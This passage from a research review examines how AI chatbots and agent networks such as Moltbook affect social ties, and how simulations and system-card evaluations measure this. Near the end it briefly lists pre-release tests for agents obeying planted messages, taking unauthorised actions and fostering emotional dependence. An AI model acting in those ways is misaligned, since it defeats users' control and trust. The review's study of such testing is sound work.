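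*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that chatting with Replika, an app designed for companionship, had no significant effect on people's social interactions or relationships. The study assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for 21 days. Both groups gave up some time each day, so the comparison measures the effect of spending that time with a chatbot instead of on word games.

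A longer study without random assignment suggests the opposite. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to chatbot characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person. The association was modest, between −0.14 and −0.17 in standardised units, depending on the measure of use.

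Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. People who already had little company may have turned to the chatbot for that reason. The short Replika trial avoids this problem but would miss an effect that takes months to build up. It also assigned a companion to people who might never have sought one, while Character.AI's heaviest users are those who most wanted one. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows how a year of voluntary use affects a person's ties.

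Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone spends an evening with a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend loses company too. A survey of chatbot users would not measure the friend's loss.

### Public question forums

Researchers can see directly whether people have stopped asking questions on a public forum. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) examines Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. It estimates that activity fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. These comparisons make it less likely that a general decline in posting explains the drop.

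Fewer questions on a public forum mean fewer recorded exchanges between askers and answerers, but not necessarily fewer lasting relationships, because most people there are strangers who may never interact again. The network also doesn't record the loss to other people with the same problem, who can read an answer on a forum but not one from someone else's private assistant.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, likewise found fewer questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, but no sign of decline in developer communities on Reddit. They suggest that stronger social bonds protected the Reddit communities. If so, assistants may most easily replace contacts that people valued only for their answers.

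## What do networks made up only of AI agents show?

Moltbook is laid out like Reddit, with posts, comments, upvotes and topic communities called submolts, but only AI agents are meant to take part, while people watch. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Researchers have used it to study how agents form ties with each other.

Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner installs a file of instructions from Moltbook, and the agent then fetches a checklist from the site at regular intervals. Following this list, it checks the feed and may comment or post. It keeps no memory from one session to the next.

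The site was still active in the summer of 2026, though less so than at first. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) collected 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments by 183,565 accounts up to 31 July. Activity peaked in the second week. Comments later levelled off, while posts kept falling. The October version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents, only slightly more than the July count. Perhaps few new agents joined in between, but the two teams collected their data separately.

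### One site, several networks

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) maps Moltbook's first three and a half days. It counts a tie from one agent to another if the first had replied to anything the second had written. The resulting network had 5,981 agents and 70,145 directed ties. About a fifth of the ties were returned, though other researchers found far less reciprocity.

| Study | Period | What a tie means | Reciprocity | Modularity |
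|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | replied to the other's post or comment | 0.197 | 0.303 |
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | commented directly on the other's post | 0.010 | 0.299 |
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | posted in the same submolt | undirected | 0.653 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | interacted with the other | 0.033 | not given |

Different definitions of a tie could explain much of the gap between the first two rows. Suppose Emil writes a post, Carla comments on it, and Emil replies to her comment. Holtz would record a tie in each direction, but Price and colleagues would record only Carla's tie to Emil, because their data contained no replies to comments. In Holtz's network, 6,899 pairs of agents had replied to each other, and roughly 8,000 comments were replies to other comments. Such replies could account for most of the mutual pairs, though the published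 figures don't show whether they do.

Zerhoudi and colleagues contrast their 3.3% with 22% on Twitter. The Twitter figure is for follows, which last until someone cancels them, so it is a poor benchmark for comments.

Modularity depends even more clearly on how a tie is defined. When a tie means posting in the same submolt, the definition itself creates groups, as it did with the chat rooms in Huq's experiment. Price and colleagues found that 35.2% of these ties crossed between the groups their algorithm detected, compared with 69.6% of comment ties over the same twelve days. Leaving out submolts with more than 100 members raised modularity to 0.90 among the 804 agents that remained.

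Even the similar values of 0.303 and 0.299 aren't directly comparable. Price's team used a resolution setting that doubles the share of ties expected by chance, which lowers the score of any given grouping. (The 0.90 comes from the standard setting.)

### Is clustering high or low?

Holtz reports a global clustering of 0.043 and a mean local clustering of 0.470 for the same network. A few agents with very many ties can produce this gap. For example, suppose one busy agent replies to 100 others, and those 100 are split into 50 pairs whose members also reply to each other. Each of the 100 has two contacts, the busy agent and its own partner, and these two are tied, so its local clustering is 1. The busy agent's contacts make 4,950 possible pairs, of which only 50 are tied. Mean local clustering is therefore 0.99, but global clustering is 0.03.

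Moltbook's early network had a similar shape. The median agent had replied to one other agent, while the mean was 11.7. Agents with many ties tended to be connected to agents with few. Degree assortativity, the correlation between the numbers of ties held by the agents at either end of a tie, was −0.210. This coefficient describes differences in activity and does not measure homophily by opinion or interest.

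Researchers disagree about whether clustering on the site is high. Holtz describes local clustering as high, whereas *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports an average of 0.109 and calls it low. Hou and Ji found more clustering than in nearly all the human networks they examined. They give the global formula, but a value near Holtz's 0.043 would be unlikely to exceed the values for almost every human network. They may have calculated a local mean instead, or the human figures, which they took from earlier publications, may have been calculated with a different formula.

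Another of Hou and Ji's results is hard to reconcile with high clustering. They shuffled the ties while keeping each agent's number of ties fixed, and found that the real network was more clustered than the shuffled ones. Yet nearly every kind of connected group of three agents, including triangles, was rarer in the real network. Shuffling doesn't change the total number of ties, and each tie belongs to one group of three for every other agent in the network. So if fewer groups in the real network contain any ties, those groups must contain more ties on average, and some densely connected kind of group must be more common. One of the few exceptions might account for the difference. But Hou and Ji counted these groups in a random sample of 5,000 agents, which may have contained fewer ties than the shuffled networks they compared it with.

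### Hubs that hold the network together

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) applied the removal test to a network of nearly 40,000 agents, where a tie meant that one agent had commented on another's post. The table shows the size of the largest connected component after the removals, as a share of its original size.

| Agents removed | At random | Those that received comments from the most agents | Those that commented on the most agents |
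|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing the 1% of agents that commented on the widest range of other agents' posts cut off about a quarter of the network. This is most likely because many agents posted but never commented, and their only ties came from a few very busy commenters. One account wrote 120,969 comments, almost 8% of the total.

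Some of the busiest commenters on the site were probably coordinated, which weakens the suggestion by Sodano and colleagues that societies of AI agents may become centralised without anyone coordinating them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) found four accounts that produced 32% of all comments in his data and were synchronised to within a second. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. If accounts like these were among the hubs that Sodano's team removed, the test partly shows how much of the network was spam.

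The busiest commenters also weren't the agents that attracted the most attention. Price and colleagues ranked agents separately for commenting on widely read accounts and for receiving comments from active ones, and the two top-20 lists had no names in common. Using only one of these rankings to look for centrality capture would miss half of the central accounts.

### Less reciprocity than Reddit

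Di Ciocco and colleagues made the fairest comparison with a human network. They compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, starting when Reddit first let users create communities, and defined a tie the same way for both. They counted how often each of 13 patterns of ties among three accounts occurred. Patterns with mutual ties were more common on Reddit. The only pattern more common on Moltbook was one account commenting on two others that don't respond and have no ties with each other.

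This result may reflect a few very active agents more than typical ones. An agent that comments on 1,000 others, none of which interact with each other, creates 499,500 such patterns. Moltbook's commenters averaged about 390 comments each, compared with 62 on Reddit, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this difference in activity. Comparing each network with shuffled versions that keep every account's number of ties would show how much of the difference in patterns remains.

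Other evidence still suggests that conversation is rare on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of post authors never commented under their own post, and that in 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply.

### Do the communities last?

Researchers could measure how stable communities are from day to day by calculating how many of the agents grouped together on one day are still together the next. On Moltbook, most agents didn't stay long enough for this measure to be informative. In the twelve days that Price and colleagues studied, the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was 2.48 minutes. Among agents with at least five actions in the 40-day data, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when collection ended, though some may have returned later.

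*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that influence was concentrated only temporarily and that no agent remained dominant.

Overall measures such as reciprocity and modularity can stay steady despite this turnover, so a stable score doesn't show that the same agents keep interacting. Price and colleagues found that the median number of agents in the daily comment network more than doubled after 4 February, from 1,742 to 3,725, while median daily reciprocity changed only from 0.57% to 0.45%.

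The submolts outlasted most of their members, but Di Ciocco and colleagues found that posts in them drifted away from the topics their names suggested. This did not happen on early Reddit.

### Do similar agents connect?

Shared interests have little influence on which Moltbook communities (submolts) agents comment in. Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped submolts that shared many commenters and measured how similar their topics were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.426, compared with 0.347 when they shuffled the topics. On Reddit, the corresponding figures were 0.609 and 0.344.

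Moltbook's agents may differ too little for homophily to show. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62% described themselves in terms of AI or technology. They also found that 97.9% never posted in a submolt that matched their description, so these descriptions may be a poor measure of what an agent writes about.

Chirper.ai, an older Twitter-like network of AI agents, provides clearer evidence of homophily. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, by Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, followed more than 70,000 agents for a year and scored how masculine or feminine the language in each agent's posts was every week. These scores changed over time, but agents tended to follow others with similar scores.

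With repeated data on both language and follow ties, the study could test for selection and influence separately. It found evidence of both.

The character description an owner gives an agent complicates this result. An agent described as a football fan may follow other football fans and, during a tournament, start writing more like them even if it never reads their posts. This is the hidden-trait problem that Shalizi and Thomas describe for people, but with AI agents, researchers can solve it by running their own agents and assigning the descriptions at random. They could also randomise which posts each agent sees, which would test influence directly.

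### Who is behind the agents?

On Moltbook, it is often unclear whether an agent or a person wrote a post. Ning Li reports that anyone with an access key could post as any registered agent. He also cites the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, infer that there were no bot farms, because they found that almost every X account linked to an agent controlled exactly one. But one person can open many X accounts. In their data, 71.1% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography, which is what throwaway accounts would look like.

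Ning Li tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its checklist should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person who tells it to post makes them less regular. For each agent, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. He treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

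These shares depend heavily on the method. A version of Li's paper dated five days earlier used a shorter period and included agents with only three posts. It classified 26.5% of agents as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced.

Irregular timing is also weak evidence of a person. Suppose an agent checks the site at fixed intervals and posts with probability $p$ each time. The ratio is then

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

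where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps and $\mu$ is their mean. An agent that posts at one check in ten has an expected ratio of 0.95, and with only a few posts it could easily exceed 1 by chance. To fall below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three checks in four. An entirely autonomous but selective agent could therefore count as human-influenced.

Zerhoudi and colleagues treat irregular timing as a sign of automation. They found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents still present near the end of their data. Many of these agents acted several times within a second and then paused, which is too fast for a person typing, although a person may have written the script.

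Li's best evidence comes from a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing. The paper compares this with an overall share of 36.9%, which is close to the figure in its earlier version. The overall share in the current version is 54.8%, which makes the difference smaller but still large. The difference suggests that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but not that those owners wrote the posts.

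### What the platform's rules produce

Moltbook's instruction files explain some of its structure. Every code example that Zerhoudi and colleagues found in them posts to a single submolt, m/general, which held 63.4% of all posts in the 40-day data. Automated posts creating cryptocurrency tokens made up 64.1% of m/general's content, but without them it would still hold about 38% of the remaining posts. Holtz found that it held 67.8% of posts in the site's first few days.

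Zerhoudi's team used archived copies of the instructions to compare behaviour before and after six changes. A change on 5 February cut the interval between an agent's checks from several hours to 30 minutes. The share of posts that received any comment then fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, because posts increased faster than comments.

Three days later, the site limited agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. New agents' average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0, almost entirely because they commented less. The limit may not explain the whole drop, because new agents now averaged about 0.4 comments, far below the 20 allowed, and the site was also attracting accounts that mainly posted in bulk. None of the six comparisons had a group of agents that kept the old instructions, so other changes at the same time could have contributed.

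The lack of memory between sessions could reduce reciprocity. An agent that finds posts through a feed and doesn't remember who commented on its own posts has little opportunity to comment on theirs. Giving a random half of the agents a list of recent commenters on their posts would test whether low reciprocity comes from the models or from this design.

Many agents probably also run on the same few models. Only 1.5% of agents name a model in their description, and 89% of those name Claude. If thousands of agents share a model and similar instructions, their behaviour can't be treated as thousands of independent observations.

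### From agents' ties to people's ties

Moltbook is evidence of how agents form ties under a particular checklist, feed and set of limits. Under these conditions, some agents comment very widely and few return to a conversation. Researchers can't infer from this how the same models would behave with other instructions. Laboratory tests are better for studying a model's preferences because they control what it sees before it chooses a tie.

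The evidence also can't show how agents change ties between people, because the network contains none. Half of the first comments on Moltbook posts arrived within 55 seconds. If similar agents joined a forum for people, they would often answer before any person did. An agent's commenting record would look the same whether members then stopped answering each other or joined in because a discussion had already begun.

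Even the direction of the ties may differ. Moltbook's busiest agents comment on posts without being asked, whereas people usually call on Grok.

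## Can simulations predict the effect before release?

Moltbook contains no ties between people, and an experiment can only measure an AI's effect once people are using it. Researchers can get an earlier estimate by simulating the people as well. In an agent-based simulation, a program represents each person separately, gives everyone behavioral rules, and lets a network develop step by step. The "agents" are simulated individuals of any kind, and many of these models involve no AI.

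### Moving a tie or changing one's mind

*Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions* (Holme and Newman, 2006) describes a simple model in which ties and opinions change together. At each step, the program picks a person at random. With probability $\phi$, she takes one of her ties at random and moves its other end to a random person who shares her opinion (selection). Otherwise, she adopts the opinion of a random contact (influence). The total number of ties never changes.

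The office of eight, before the AI account arrived, could develop like this:

| Event | Ties between camps | For and against the move |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 and 4 |
| Carla moves her tie with Emil to Alice | 1 | 4 and 4 |
| Farid adopts Dora's opinion | 3 | 5 and 3 |
| Farid moves his ties with Emil, Greta and Hugo to supporters, one at a time | 0 | 5 and 3 |

Carla and Alice already had a tie, so they now have two, which the model allows. When Farid changed his mind, the number of ties between the camps briefly rose because he now disagreed with three of his old contacts. Once no ties connect people who disagree, the camps stay separate permanently.

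The office can also split without anyone changing their mind. Whenever a step falls on one of the two ties between the camps, the person either moves the tie, with probability $\phi$, or changes sides. The chance that both ties disappear before anyone changes sides is therefore $\phi^2$, which is 81% if $\phi$ is 0.9 and 1% if $\phi$ is 0.1.

Holme and Newman simulated networks of up to 3,200 people, with an average of four ties each and one possible opinion for every ten people. Every network ended with no ties between people who disagreed, but the sizes of the groups depended on $\phi$. The network broke into many small groups when $\phi$ was above about 0.458, and formed one giant like-minded community and some small groups when it was below that. Near this threshold, a slight change in behaviour could transform the network, so an AI with a small effect on individuals might have a large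 effect on a community or hardly any, depending on how close the community already was to the threshold.

The value of 0.458 changes with the number of ties and opinions. *A multi-opinion evolving voter model with infinitely many phase transitions* (2013) reports a different kind of transition under another rule for moving ties.

### Adding an AI to the model

If a modeller adds the AI account to the office as a ninth member with a tie to everyone, she has to decide several things she can't learn from the model.

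The simulation's result depends partly on whether the AI has an opinion. If the AI supports the move and never changes its mind, Emil's chance of becoming a supporter when he next copies a contact rises from 1 in 4 to 2 in 5, and Greta's rises from zero to 1 in 4. If nobody ever replaced a contact, everyone would eventually support the move. But this result follows from modeling the AI as a colleague whom nobody can persuade, so it isn't evidence that real employees would copy a chatbot.

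Giving the AI no opinion causes a different problem. People in the model move ties only to those who agree with them, so nobody could form a new tie to the AI. It could only lose its eight ties, however useful its answers were.

The modeller must also decide whether ties to the AI replace ties to people. If she keeps the total number of ties fixed, as Holme and Newman do, every tie to the AI means one fewer tie between people, so she has assumed that assistants crowd out people rather than tested it. Their model also picks everyone equally often, whereas an account like Grok replies to thousands of people but can't follow anyone.

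A simulation can include an AI mediator without adding a node for it. In Holme and Newman's model, moved ties always go to someone who agrees, and a better model of a mediator that softens arguments would change that destination. The chat experiment by Huq and colleagues suggests that lowering $\phi$, so that people move their ties less often, would be wrong, because AI assistance there affected who moved and where, but hardly how often.

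Participants in that experiment made at least fifteen group changes for every person who changed their stance, which roughly corresponds to a $\phi$ above 0.9. The threshold of 0.458 doesn't apply, though, because the experiment used small chat rooms and not a large network with hundreds of opinions.

Models of this kind can also represent an AI that introduces people to each other. In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) simulated recommenders that favour people with many contacts in common. The resulting networks were more prone to polarised opinions, even though the recommendations did not depend on anyone's opinions.

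### Language models in place of rules

Rules like these leave out what people write. In newer simulations, a language model simulates each person. It receives the posts that person would see and generates their next action.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a platform with 500 simulated users, whose age, party, religion and other traits came from an American election survey. At each step, a randomly chosen user could write a post about the news, repost something or follow someone. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made these decisions after reading a feed of ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

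After 10,000 steps, the average E-I index was −0.84, meaning that only about 8% of follow ties crossed party lines. The Gini coefficient of follower counts was 0.83. Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes to the platform:

- showing posts from unfollowed accounts in chronological order
- playing down posts that already had many reposts
- boosting posts from the other party
- boosting posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning
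- hiding follower and repost counts
- hiding users' biographies

Chronological order reduced the Gini coefficient to 0.51 but didn't reduce homophily. Boosting empathetic posts had the largest effect on homophily, raising the E-I index to −0.74, which means about 13% of ties crossed party lines. Boosting posts from the other party had little effect on any outcome.

The evidence is stronger for the fall in the Gini coefficient than for the improvement in the E-I index. Each version of the platform ran five times. Without any intervention, the Gini coefficient varied only between 0.82 and 0.84, so a fall to 0.51 is far outside normal variation. But the E-I index varied between −0.89 and −0.74, and one run of the unchanged platform did as well as the average for the best of six interventions, so some of that improvement could be luck.

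Larooij and Törnberg made the interventions more extreme than a company would, and treat the results as upper limits on what real platforms could achieve. These limits hold only if people respond no more strongly than the simulated users. If the users simulated with GPT-4o-mini stick to their assigned party more rigidly than people do, the same change could have a larger effect on a real platform.

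*Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 agents that started with only an opinion and some random ties. Each agent wrote reasons for its opinion, chose whether to address an existing contact or a stranger, and updated its opinion after reading the messages it received. Most neutral agents moved left or right. The share of interactions within the same camp rose by between 157% and 383%, depending on the issue, and reached between 48.5% and 88.3%.

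Much of this rise could have happened without any preference for similar partners. At the start, 40% of agents were neutral. If the rest were split evenly between two camps, 18% of random pairs would have been in the same camp. If the neutral agents had then all joined a camp, leaving the two equal in size, that share would have risen by 178%, to 50%. Chance would produce the highest figure, 88.3%, only if one camp held about 94% of the agents, so that figure is better evidence of homophily, although the camps were unequal. Assortativity is a better guide because it accounts for the size of the camps. An earlier version of the study, *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (2025), lists it among the measures the team calculated.

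The outcome also depended on the prompt. Right-leaning agents sometimes moved left after talking to an agent that agreed with them, while left-leaning agents never moved right. When Piao and colleagues had agents check their own messages and opinions for consistency, the two camps ended up roughly equal, as they tend to be in the real world. The journal version drops "human-like" from its title and calls the system a "synthetic testbed" for hypothetical interventions, which seems a fairer description.

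In this testbed, changing the structure of an already polarised network did little to reduce polarisation. Making agents more open to other opinions worked better. If people behaved the same way, an AI that only introduced opponents to each other in a divided community would achieve little.

### Checking simulated networks against real ones

Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, let ties and opinions change together, as Holme and Newman did, but started from real networks. They took about 1,000 very active users from each of three online discussions: COVID-19 vaccines and the war in Ukraine on Twitter, and the 2024 US election on Bluesky. At each of 2,000 steps, one simulated user read a few posts and wrote a new one. Then, with probability $p$, a language model chose one of the user's ties to drop and a new one to add.

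The team compared the results with the real networks. They tested five language models, a model that treats opinions as numbers and follows fixed equations, and a version that made random changes. The table shows the average error, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Dataset and measure | Random changes | Equations | Five language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, modularity | 0.116 | 0.064 | 0.026–0.029 |
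| COVID-19, assortativity | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.029–0.033 |
| Ukraine, modularity | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.019–0.023 |
| Ukraine, assortativity | 0.191 | 0.091 | 0.077–0.084 |
| Bluesky, modularity | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.016–0.024 |
| Bluesky, assortativity | 0.101 | 0.002 | 0.006–0.013 |

The language models came closer than the equations on every measure here except assortativity on Bluesky. This is a more demanding check than most simulations get, but it isn't a prediction. Gu and colleagues report the value of $p$ that best reproduced each real network, from 0.03 for Bluesky to 0.5 for Ukraine. Someone forecasting the effect of a new AI agent couldn't choose $p$ this way, because the later network wouldn't exist yet.

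At a $p$ of 0.03, a run of 2,000 steps moves only about 60 ties. A simulation that starts from a real network and barely changes it will probably still resemble that network at the end, so the comparison needs another baseline in which no ties change.

When Gu and colleagues tested predictions of opinions, they scored only the users who changed their stance, because most users never do and a model that predicts no change would score 80–90%. On this test the language models were right 34% to 46% of the time, compared with 33% for random changes and 34% to 41% for the equations. The language models were much better at reproducing the overall network than at predicting how individual opinions changed.

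The team also varied whom the simulated platform suggested as new contacts in the COVID-19 discussion. Final modularity was 0.711 when it suggested friends of friends, 0.689 when it suggested random users, and 0.679 when it suggested the most distant users. This order fits the findings of Santos, Lelkes and Levin. But the gap of 0.022 between friends of friends and random users is smaller than the language models' average error in matching the real network. The order could still be right if the error affects all versions equally.

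Gu and colleagues report that recommending friends of friends also increased "stance polarisation" the most. They define this as the difference between the share of posts in favour and the share against. An evenly divided population scores 0 and a unanimous one scores 1, so the measure is closer to one-sidedness than polarisation.

### What language models look for in a contact

Simulated networks depend on how language models choose ties. *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) tests this using more than a million decisions from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. In the main tests, each new member of a growing network saw 50 existing members and chose three to connect with.

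When the list showed only how many connections each member had, the models mostly chose the best-connected members. This preference was stronger than in ordinary preferential attachment, where someone with twice as many connections is twice as likely to gain the next one. When the list also showed a trait, the models tended to choose similar members. Political orientation and religious practice divided the networks most, while age and gender had weaker effects.

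Simulated users like these favour popularity, so they would probably make any AI account with a large initial following even more central. A forecast of centrality capture might then reflect how language models process a list of numbers rather than how people decide whom to follow.

The list itself may produce much of this behaviour, because a model given only a connection count and a political label has nothing else to base its choice on. In a 2024 preprint by Papachristou and Yuan, the list included hobbies, locations and favourite colours, and the models chose people with the same favourite colour about as readily as people with the same hobby. Papachristou and Yuan point out that people also form groups around trivial similarities, but few people would choose their friends by favourite colour.

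The published version, *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs* (2025), reports strong agreement between the models and people in a controlled survey. The models favoured similar people in friendship networks and dissimilar people in organisations. These results are encouraging, but people who choose from a list in a survey, like the models, have little information beyond that list. As with the workers who imagined asking a colleague for help, their answers may differ from what they do.

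Homophily can be much weaker when nobody gives the agents a list of possible contacts. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) placed 50 agents in a simulated world with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The agents had memories and could contact anyone or no one. They showed no preference for forming ties with agents from the same region and only a weak one for agents with similar personalities. Early contact was broad, but most pairs soon stopped talking and a few lasted. The emotions and traits that two agents expressed in their first two hours of contact predicted a lasting tie better than their personalities did.

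Language models may also differ in how central they themselves become. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), 100 agents exchanged information to answer questions or debate. Each experiment used two types of agent, which differed in their underlying model, its size or its instructions. Lasting gaps in centrality developed between the types. Whether stronger or weaker models became central depended on the models, the prompts and the task. When weaker models were central, the network spread more false information.

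Part of the gap comes from the set-up, although Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe the network as autonomous. The program that brought agents together was more likely to select a type that was already prominent, so types with an early lead had more chances to gain ties. The agents then decided how much weight to give each connection. The experiment still gives a reason not to treat AI accounts as a single, fixed type in a simulation, since a company could change how central an account becomes by updating its model or prompt.

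### The right shape for the wrong reasons

*LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024) reports that a language model produced networks with a realistic overall structure, but tied people to political allies more often than real-world measures suggest. Giving the simulated people interests didn't help, because the interests the model generated were politically stereotyped. The model seemed to underestimate homophily by race, ethnicity and religion.

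Such errors could hide the effect of an AI agent. If simulated users already have an E-I index of −0.84, an AI that divides them further can lower it by at most 0.16. The simulation might also understate the effect of an AI that brings people together, because the simulated users resist change, or overstate it, because there is so much segregation to remove.

In a study by Gu and colleagues, language models made different choices but produced similar networks. The researchers showed several models the same sequence of situations and asked each which tie to drop and which to add. Two models made the same two choices in only about 30% of cases, yet all five models matched the real networks about equally well on modularity. At 30% agreement, two models can't both have chosen the right people more than 65% of the time, and they may have done so far less often.

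This matters because selection and influence can produce the same final network, as in the tax discussion, but an AI can affect them differently. If people sort themselves by leaving unpleasant conversations, a mediator that softens the tone could keep the groups mixed. But if they sort by persuasion, the mediator might make no difference or even speed up the sorting.

The choice of language model can also change the outcome. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, fixed the network in advance and let only opinions change. Two language models produced different patterns on comparable networks. In the world built by Alisch and colleagues, agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash formed more connections than those running on Qwen3.5, the model in the main experiment, but engaged with the platforms only superficially. Many other simulations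 use models from 2024, such as GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to test each one.

Results can also vary between runs of the same simulation. Alisch and colleagues ran their simulation ten times from the same starting point, and 32 of 37 measures were stable. The other five, including assortativity and regional homophily, all described the network. They may look unstable partly because the patterns they measure were weak or absent on average. Still, a single run would be a poor basis for predicting whether an AI will divide people, and Alisch and colleagues say most published findings come from one run.

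### Predicting a result that the modeller hasn't seen

A better test is whether a simulation can predict the effect of a change. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, where they showed 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 posts. Replacing two of these posts with news raised the share of likes, comments, reposts and follows that went to news from 1.1% to 7.6%. Replacing four raised it to 12.0%. The effect was in the same direction as in an earlier study with people, and similar in size after adjusting for how much news each study added.

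But the human results were already public, and the two studies measured different things. The earlier study recorded how much news people watched, while the simulation counted actions such as likes. The comparison also didn't cover the largest effect, which came from moving two news posts to the top of the feed and raised the share to 40.8%. The human study only added news. Each simulated user processed all 40 posts at once, so this result could reflect how a language model treats the beginning of a long text, which may differ from how a person scrolls. The outcome was engagement with news, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that the simulation can predict ties between people.

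Validating a simulation of an AI agent's effect on a network would require withholding the result from the modeller. The modeller could use data from before the agent's release, but would have to fix the prompts and settings, run the simulation many times, and publish a predicted range for each measure. The prediction should cover the human-only network and state how ties are defined.

A simulation also has to predict what happens without the AI. In the earlier example of a staggered release, 70 ties between camps remained with the AI and 80 without it. A simulation that predicts 70 for both communities is exactly right about the one with the AI, but it misses the AI's effect, which was a loss of 10 ties.

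Modellers should apply the same test to simpler forecasts. They could predict that nothing will change, that the previous trend will continue, or that people will follow the rules of Holme and Newman. If a simulation with language models isn't more accurate than these forecasts, its realistic conversations haven't improved the prediction.

Published experiments are less suitable for testing simulations, because a language model's training data may include the results, which it could repeat instead of predicting. Trials with unpublished results avoid this problem. One candidate is the freelancer trial that De Stefano and Oseguera planned. Modellers would need to publish their predictions of AI's effect on how often teammates consult each other before the trial's results appear.

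The hardest effects to predict would be the most informative tests. In the Honduran villages, for example, the effect on participants' ties reversed depending on how many households took part. A simulation that predicted a similar reversal for an AI assistant, in a trial whose results nobody had seen, would deserve far more trust than one that matched a network's modularity. One success wouldn't be enough, though, because a modeller who guesses whether ties will increase or decrease is right about half the time. The same modeller would be right in five trials out of five only about 1 time in 32.

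## What do evaluations before release miss, and what would fill the gap?

AI companies usually test a new model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour and publish the results in a system card. Some of these tests are related to network structure because they cover people's relationships with an AI or how AI agents deal with each other. But they score the AI's behaviour rather than the ties between people.

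### What the tests score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes standards under which the model shouldn't encourage anyone to form an exclusive or dependent relationship with it. With teenagers, the model also shouldn't present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships, and it should encourage those who need support to turn to parents, teachers or other trusted people.

OpenAI tests for emotional reliance with simulated users, who have long conversations with the model designed to draw out bad responses. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. A score of 95% could mean that every conversation of 20 messages contains one bad message, or that one conversation in 20 consists entirely of bad messages, and these would probably affect users quite differently.

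| Test | Outcome | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, simulated users | messages that comply with policy | one message |
| Emotional reliance, under-18s | behaviour that meets standards for teenagers | one difficult case |
| Office work | unauthorised messages, purchases and other actions | one task |
| Planted message board | engaging with other agents' messages or obeying them | one agent's run |
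| Replay of past coding tasks | misaligned actions | one final turn |
| Chained tasks | actions beyond what the user authorised | a series of 7 or 12 tasks |

None of the evaluations in the table measures ties between people. A model that tells a lonely teenager to talk to a parent passes the test whether or not a real teenager would follow the advice. Other companies choose their own tests, so the table doesn't represent the whole industry.

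OpenAI has broadened its tests over time. Its first emotional reliance test, described in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, checked that the model produced no disallowed content about unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed experts. It covers everyday situations, such as a difficult relationship or supporting someone the user cares about, whereas most earlier tests focused on emergencies. These situations involve other people, but the benchmark evaluates the AI's responses.

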